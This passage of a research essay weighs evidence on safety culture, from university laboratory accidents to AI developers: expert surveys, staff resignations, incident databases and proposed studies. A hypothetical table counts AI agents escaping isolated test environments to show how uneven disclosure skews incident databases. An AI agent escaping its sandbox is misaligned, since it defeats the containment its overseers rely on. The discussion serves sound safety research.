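- In April 2011 Michele Dufault, a student at Yale, died when her hair caught in a lathe while she was working in a machine shop at night.

In the first two cases, somebody had already recognised the hazard. At Los Angeles, people didn't change what they wore after the inspectors' finding. At Texas Tech, the limit was not written down and nobody checked that people followed it. The US Chemical Safety Board also found that lessons from earlier near misses at Texas Tech had not reached the people who needed them.

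Accidents like these led to the National Research Council review of 2014. The review describes a scale of safety cultures on which a "reactive" organisation does "a lot every time we have an accident". University chemistry had roughly fit that description. The review based its recommendations mostly on research in industry, because there was so little from universities. For example, it cites evidence from chemical plants, oil and gas extraction and health care that involving workers is associated with better safety.

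Surveys suggest that researchers' confidence is a poor guide to their safety. In 2012 the University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety, the journal *Nature* and a software company surveyed about 2,400 scientists. About 86% thought their laboratory was a safe place to work, yet nearly half had been injured in a laboratory. More than a quarter of the junior researchers had suffered an injury they never reported to their supervisor. Scientists chose whether to answer, so the percentages may not apply to everyone. But a supervisor who relied on his students' impressions, or on the injuries they reported, could easily overestimate his laboratory's safety.

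Very few studies connect climate with outcomes in university laboratories. Christian and colleagues include one, in which Tsung-Chih Wu and colleagues surveyed 920 people who worked in these laboratories, from professors to cleaners. Wu's team compared the climate with how much people voluntarily did for safety. The same people reported both at the same time, which is a weakness of most research on behaviour, and the study did not cover injuries.

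In a 2020 review in *Nature Chemistry*, Dominique Ménard and John Trant concluded that the study of academic laboratory safety was still underdeveloped and that nobody had gathered the data needed to tell whether attitudes and behaviour were changing. The number of accidents is also uncertain. American rules on recording workplace injuries cover employees, so a student who isn't on the payroll may not appear in the official count. Without a reliable count of accidents and a figure for the hours people spend in laboratories, no one can tell whether laboratories have been safer since 2014.

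Chemists mostly endanger themselves, but biologists who work with infectious organisms can harm outsiders, and so can people who train models. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox and died. She worked in a darkroom on the floor above the university's smallpox laboratory.

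## Evidence from machine learning: expert surveys, staff accounts and missing data

Nobody has compared safety climate with later accidents across machine-learning groups, as Morrow and colleagues did across nuclear sites, so people who argue that culture matters in this field must rely on weaker evidence. The best of it is staff accounts of particular events that somebody else can confirm. Expert opinion is a reasonable guide to what a group should try first, but not to how much it would help. Incident counts could in principle test the claim directly, but for now they are the least useful because nobody can compare them fairly between companies.

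### Leveson's judgement

Hendrycks and Woodside cited Nancy Leveson's view that safety culture is the most important factor to fix, but they quoted only part of a sentence and named no accident. They said only that she had advised on high-risk technologies in many industries, so she was probably generalising from her whole career. That career included work on several accidents that did not involve machine learning: she investigated the Therac-25 radiation machine, sat on the panel that criticised BP after the Texas City explosion, and advised the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

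Someone who has studied accidents for decades can recognise patterns that a questionnaire would miss, and Leveson's view is a good reason to look at culture early. But investigators mostly see organisations after a disaster, when bad habits are easy to find. They rarely spend as long inside organisations that have the same habits but haven't had an accident.

Her claim is also ambiguous. It could mean that poor culture causes more accidents than anything else, or that other safeguards stop working without a good culture. Even if the second claim is true, a laboratory with no monitoring could still do better to install monitoring first.

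### What surveys have asked

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked experts what companies should do when trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked experts which of 27 measures would reduce four large-scale risks, such as disruption of critical infrastructure.

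The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that questions people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the 2023 round. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | A relevant result |
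|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 of 92 experts (55%) | Whether they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI companies should do | 96% agreed that companies should report accidents and near misses |
| Uuk and colleagues | 76 of 303 experts (25%) | Whether each measure would effectively reduce each risk | 66–75% agreed for whistleblower protections, depending on the risk |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 researchers (about 15%) | How much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with now | About 70% said more, according to DailyAI |
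| AI Impacts, 2024 round | 1,580 researchers (about 10%) | The chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |

None of these results is about safety culture. Schuett and colleagues list culture among the areas they covered, but none of their 50 statements mentions safety culture. When they asked what was missing, one respondent suggested that companies should promote a culture of internal deliberation and critique, and evaluate whether they were succeeding. Another suggestion was to protect whistleblowers adequately.

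Respondents agreed with almost every statement. On average, 85% agreed with each one and under 5% disagreed, so a statement in favour of safety culture would probably have won easy approval. The answers show what experts find acceptable, but give little evidence of what they would do first.

On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents from AGI companies gave an average of 1.36 to pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, while academics and people from civil society both gave 1.91. Company staff were more favourable than the others to the 50 statements overall, so they weren't hostile to safety measures in general, but they may have been less keen on one that could stop their own projects. However, only 25 company staff took part, and the difference was not statistically significant.

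Uuk and colleagues asked about a measure closer to safety culture, "risk-focused governance structures", which they described as practices typical of high-reliability organisations. Between 59% and 79% of respondents thought it would be effective, depending on the risk. The practices were board committees, chief risk officers, ethics boards, internal auditors and a rule that several people must authorise important decisions. But a company could have all of these without the preoccupation with failure or deference to expertise that Sutcliffe and Weick described.

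The researchers also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This is a sensible way to compare measures at their best, but it takes for granted much of what safety culture is supposed to affect. If a company carries out a whistleblower policy well, its managers must already be willing to hear bad news. Uuk and colleagues recognised this gap and suggested future research on differences in organisational culture. Only six of their respondents worked in industry.

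### How much priority researchers want for safety

AI Impacts asked researchers how much priority safety research should get, not how they handle hazards in their own work. A researcher could want society to fund more safety research and still skip the tests on her own model. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as earlier rounds, so the results can be compared over time. The share of respondents who wanted safety research to get more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and barely changed in 2023.

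Low response rates make the survey results less certain. If 15% of researchers answered and 70% of those wanted more priority, the share among everyone contacted could in theory be anywhere from about 10% to about 95%. Neither extreme is plausible, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. Within each group, however, worried researchers may still have been more likely to reply.

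Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another objection. AI Impacts has received money from funders concerned about existential risk, and some researchers suspect that this influenced how it framed its questions on the subject. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers share the funders' concern. The criticism applies more to the extinction questions than to the one about research priority, but none of these questions measures whether a better reporting culture would prevent accidents.

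### Newer surveys and interviews

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing one another's reasons. The experts rated 24 risks, not ways to reduce them. They rated competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems among the most severe, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments added no further AI-specific safeguards.

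With pragmatic safeguards in place, competition was no longer among the five risks to which the experts gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. The experts evidently think the pressure to hurry can be reduced. But Saeri's team asked about all the safeguards together, so the answers don't show how much of the improvement the experts would attribute to better habits inside companies.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and nearly 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The reported questions were about the pace of development and risk. No expert ranking of risk-reduction measures from 2025 or 2026 appears to include organisational culture.

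Interviewers have come a little closer by asking experts open-ended questions. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), spreading a safety mindset through AI research was one of the main answers to how AI safety work might prevent disaster. This carries some weight because the experts weren't choosing from a list. But they were talking about changing a field, which is a much vaguer task than changing how one team responds to a failed test.

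### A question for the next survey

To find out what experts think about safety culture, researchers would have to make them compare it with something else. They could put the question like this:

> A frontier developer's staff currently act within a day on 40% of the serious warning signs they notice. The developer could make one of these changes next year, each at the same cost:
>
> A. Double the computing power for safety tests.
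>
> B. Have an outside organisation audit every model before release.
>
> C. Change how managers respond to bad news, so that staff act within a day on 80% of the serious warning signs they notice.
>
> By what percentage would each change reduce serious incidents over the following three years? Give your best estimate and a range that you are 80% sure contains the true figure.

Option C describes a result instead of using the term "safety culture", which respondents could interpret in very different ways. It also assumes the change succeeds, so a follow-up question should ask how likely the developer is to achieve it within a year. Someone who agrees with Silbey might think the change valuable but nearly impossible to bring about on demand.

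Accident investigators and engineers from aviation and nuclear power would be among the best people to ask, and Schuett and colleagues recommended adding them to future surveys. These experts' estimates would still be opinions, but wide ranges would at least show how little anyone knows.

### What staff accounts can show

Leike's resignation and Robinson's essay are testimony from company insiders. Other critics who left in 2026 had different complaints. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February because she thought advertising in ChatGPT would give the company reasons to manipulate its users, according to Scripps News. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned the same week and wrote that it had become difficult to ensure that the organisation's principles truly guided its actions. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that the industry had not internalised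 the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*).

Sharma's complaint comes closest to safety culture, since it concerns the difference between what a company says and what it does. Hitzig was mainly criticising a business model, and Coxon an entire industry. A simple count of resignations would therefore combine different kinds of complaint.

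Testimony is strongest when it describes something that others can check. For example, when OpenAI apologized for its exit agreements, it confirmed much of what former employees had said about them. A claim that a lab's culture is broken may be just as true, but outsiders have no comparable way to confirm it.

People who speak publicly are not a random sample, which is the larger problem. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of AI companies and had published 12 when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* appeared. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree and that safety teams are over-represented. Only one of the 12 had worked at Anthropic.

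If 12 of a company's 5,000 employees publicly criticise its safety culture, that number doesn't show how many employees share their view. There could easily be 12 public critics whether 50 employees (1%) hold that view or 2,000 (40%) do. Those who say nothing may be satisfied, or they may be afraid of losing their jobs and company shares.

Employees who stay have biases of their own. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

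Companies' replies should be weighed in the same way. OpenAI's denial that it fired anyone for raising concerns and Anthropic's assurance that it has stayed true to its vision are both evidence, but a spokesperson's general assurance deserves about as much weight as a former employee's general complaint. A company could provide better evidence by publishing how many concerns staff raised in a year, how long managers took to answer and how many led to a change, and by having an outside body confirm the figures.

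Barkett and colleagues propose placing many staff accounts on one timeline with safety incidents, competitors' launches and revisions to safety policies. Policy wording should become more permissive over time if companies are drifting, whereas thresholds should become stronger or more precise if they are learning. Agreement between independent accounts would support one explanation over the other.

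That is a much better use of testimony than quoting the most alarming letter. But former colleagues read one another's essays and talk to the same journalists, so ten similar accounts may not be ten independent observations. Researchers could reduce this problem by using only events that each person witnessed firsthand. They could also hide the company's name and the date from whoever judges the policy wording, so that a reputation for drifting doesn't influence the result.

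### Why incident databases cannot settle it

Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports and voluntary submissions. California and the EU now require some developers to report certain serious incidents, but their definitions differ, and no common reporting duty covers near misses or university laboratories. The databases also lack a count of training runs, tests and deployments without incidents, so their totals can be misleading.

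| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI agents in a year | 4,000 | 200 |
| Tests in which an agent escaped its isolated environment | 15 | 15 |
| Share of escapes that the developer notices and discloses | 80% | 20% |
| Escapes in the public database | 12 | 3 |
| Actual escapes per 100 tests | 0.4 | 7.5 |

Developer B's agents escape 20 times as often per test as developer A's, but the database alone makes B look four times as safe. Knowing the number of tests would correct part of this error, because the disclosed rates would be 0.3 escapes per 100 tests for A and 1.5 for B. The rest of the error arises because B discloses a smaller share of its escapes.

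Disclosure is a particular problem for research on safety culture, because a good culture should lead to more of it. If researchers compared groups' cultures with the incidents in these databases, they might find that the best groups had the most recorded incidents, much as Edmondson found with drug errors. The timing of a disclosure may also depend on what other companies do, as Anthropic's may have after the Hugging Face attack.

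Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the one American aviation uses. It would help developers find hazards but would not measure how common they are, since reporting would still be voluntary. Aviation can calculate accident rates because governments also require airlines to report accidents and someone counts the flights.

### How many groups a study would need

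Even perfect incident counts would not be enough if researchers compared only a handful of companies. A study's power is its chance of detecting a relationship that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and they call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. With n independent groups, the smallest correlation that a study can detect with 80% power is approximately

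r = tanh(2.8 ÷ √(n − 3))

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function on most scientific calculators, and 2.8 combines the 5% threshold (1.96) with the 80% target (0.84).

| Independent groups | Smallest detectable correlation, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.73 |
| 63 | 0.35 |
| 134 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.20 |

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies. If the true correlation for machine learning were the −0.24 that Beus and colleagues found for later injuries, a study of 12 companies would have only about an 11% chance of detecting it, so failing to find a link would be very weak evidence that none exists.

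A statistically significant result from such a study could also mislead. With 12 companies, a correlation has to be about 0.58 or stronger to be significant, which is more than twice the true size. Researchers need to study teams instead of companies, and probably more than 134 of them, because the −0.24 includes an adjustment for imprecise questionnaires that makes the correlation stronger.

Teams within one company resemble one another, so each adds less information than an independent team would. Suppose researchers study 200 teams, spread evenly over 12 companies, and differences between companies account for 30% of the variation in both climate and incidents. The 200 teams then provide only about as much information as 83 independent ones, and the smallest detectable correlation rises to about 0.30. Universities may be a better source of independent groups, since there are far more university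 machine-learning laboratories than frontier developers.

### Studies that researchers could run now

The simplest study would survey staff every three months. An outside body would ask members of 200 teams about their recent experience of deadlines, reporting and managers' responses. It would then use automatic logs from the following three months to count events such as runs that started without their planned evaluations and alerts that nobody answered, and divide the counts by the number of runs.

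Repeating the survey would show whether a worsening climate tends to come before or after a rise in failures. Researchers could also compare each team with itself over time, which would remove the effect of lasting differences between teams, such as how dangerous their projects are. They still couldn't rule out a temporary cause of both the worse climate and the failures, such as a launch deadline that makes people unhappy and careless in the same month. The outside assessors who now work with OpenAI and Anthropic would be well placed to collect the data if the companies allowed it.

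A rule change offers a stronger test if some teams adopt it before others. Suppose a company requires a written answer to every safety concern, starting in half its teams in March and in the rest in September. Between winter and summer, the share of runs that skip a planned evaluation falls from 12% to 6% in the early teams and from 11% to 9% in the others. In a before-and-after comparison of the early teams alone, the rule would appear to reduce the share by 6 percentage points. But the share fell by 2 points in the teams without the rule, so the estimated effect is 4 points.

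This calculation assumes that both halves would otherwise have improved equally. The assumption fails if the company starts with its worst teams, which would probably have improved anyway, or with its most enthusiastic managers.

Researchers can avoid that problem by choosing teams at random. They could give 100 of the 200 teams a new reporting channel, with a recipient outside the management line and a deadline for answers. The other 100 would keep their existing channels and get the new one a year later. Researchers should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because colleagues who sit together would soon use the same channel.

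The trial could measure success by whether each team stops a harmless fault that the researchers plant with the permission of the organisation's head. The number of reports would be a poor measure, because a new channel should increase it even if nothing becomes safer. If 40% of teams normally stop the fault and the channel raises that to 60%, a trial with 100 independent teams in each group has slightly more than an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true improvement is only 10 percentage points, the trial would need almost four times as many teams for the same chance.

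Such a trial would test one practice in particular organisations, which is consistent with the warning from Kroll and colleagues that managers cannot simply install a culture. The same channel might fail under managers who punish people for using it, so the researchers should also record how managers responded to each report. If the channel helped only where managers replied promptly and changed something, a company that copied the software but ignored the reports should expect no benefit.
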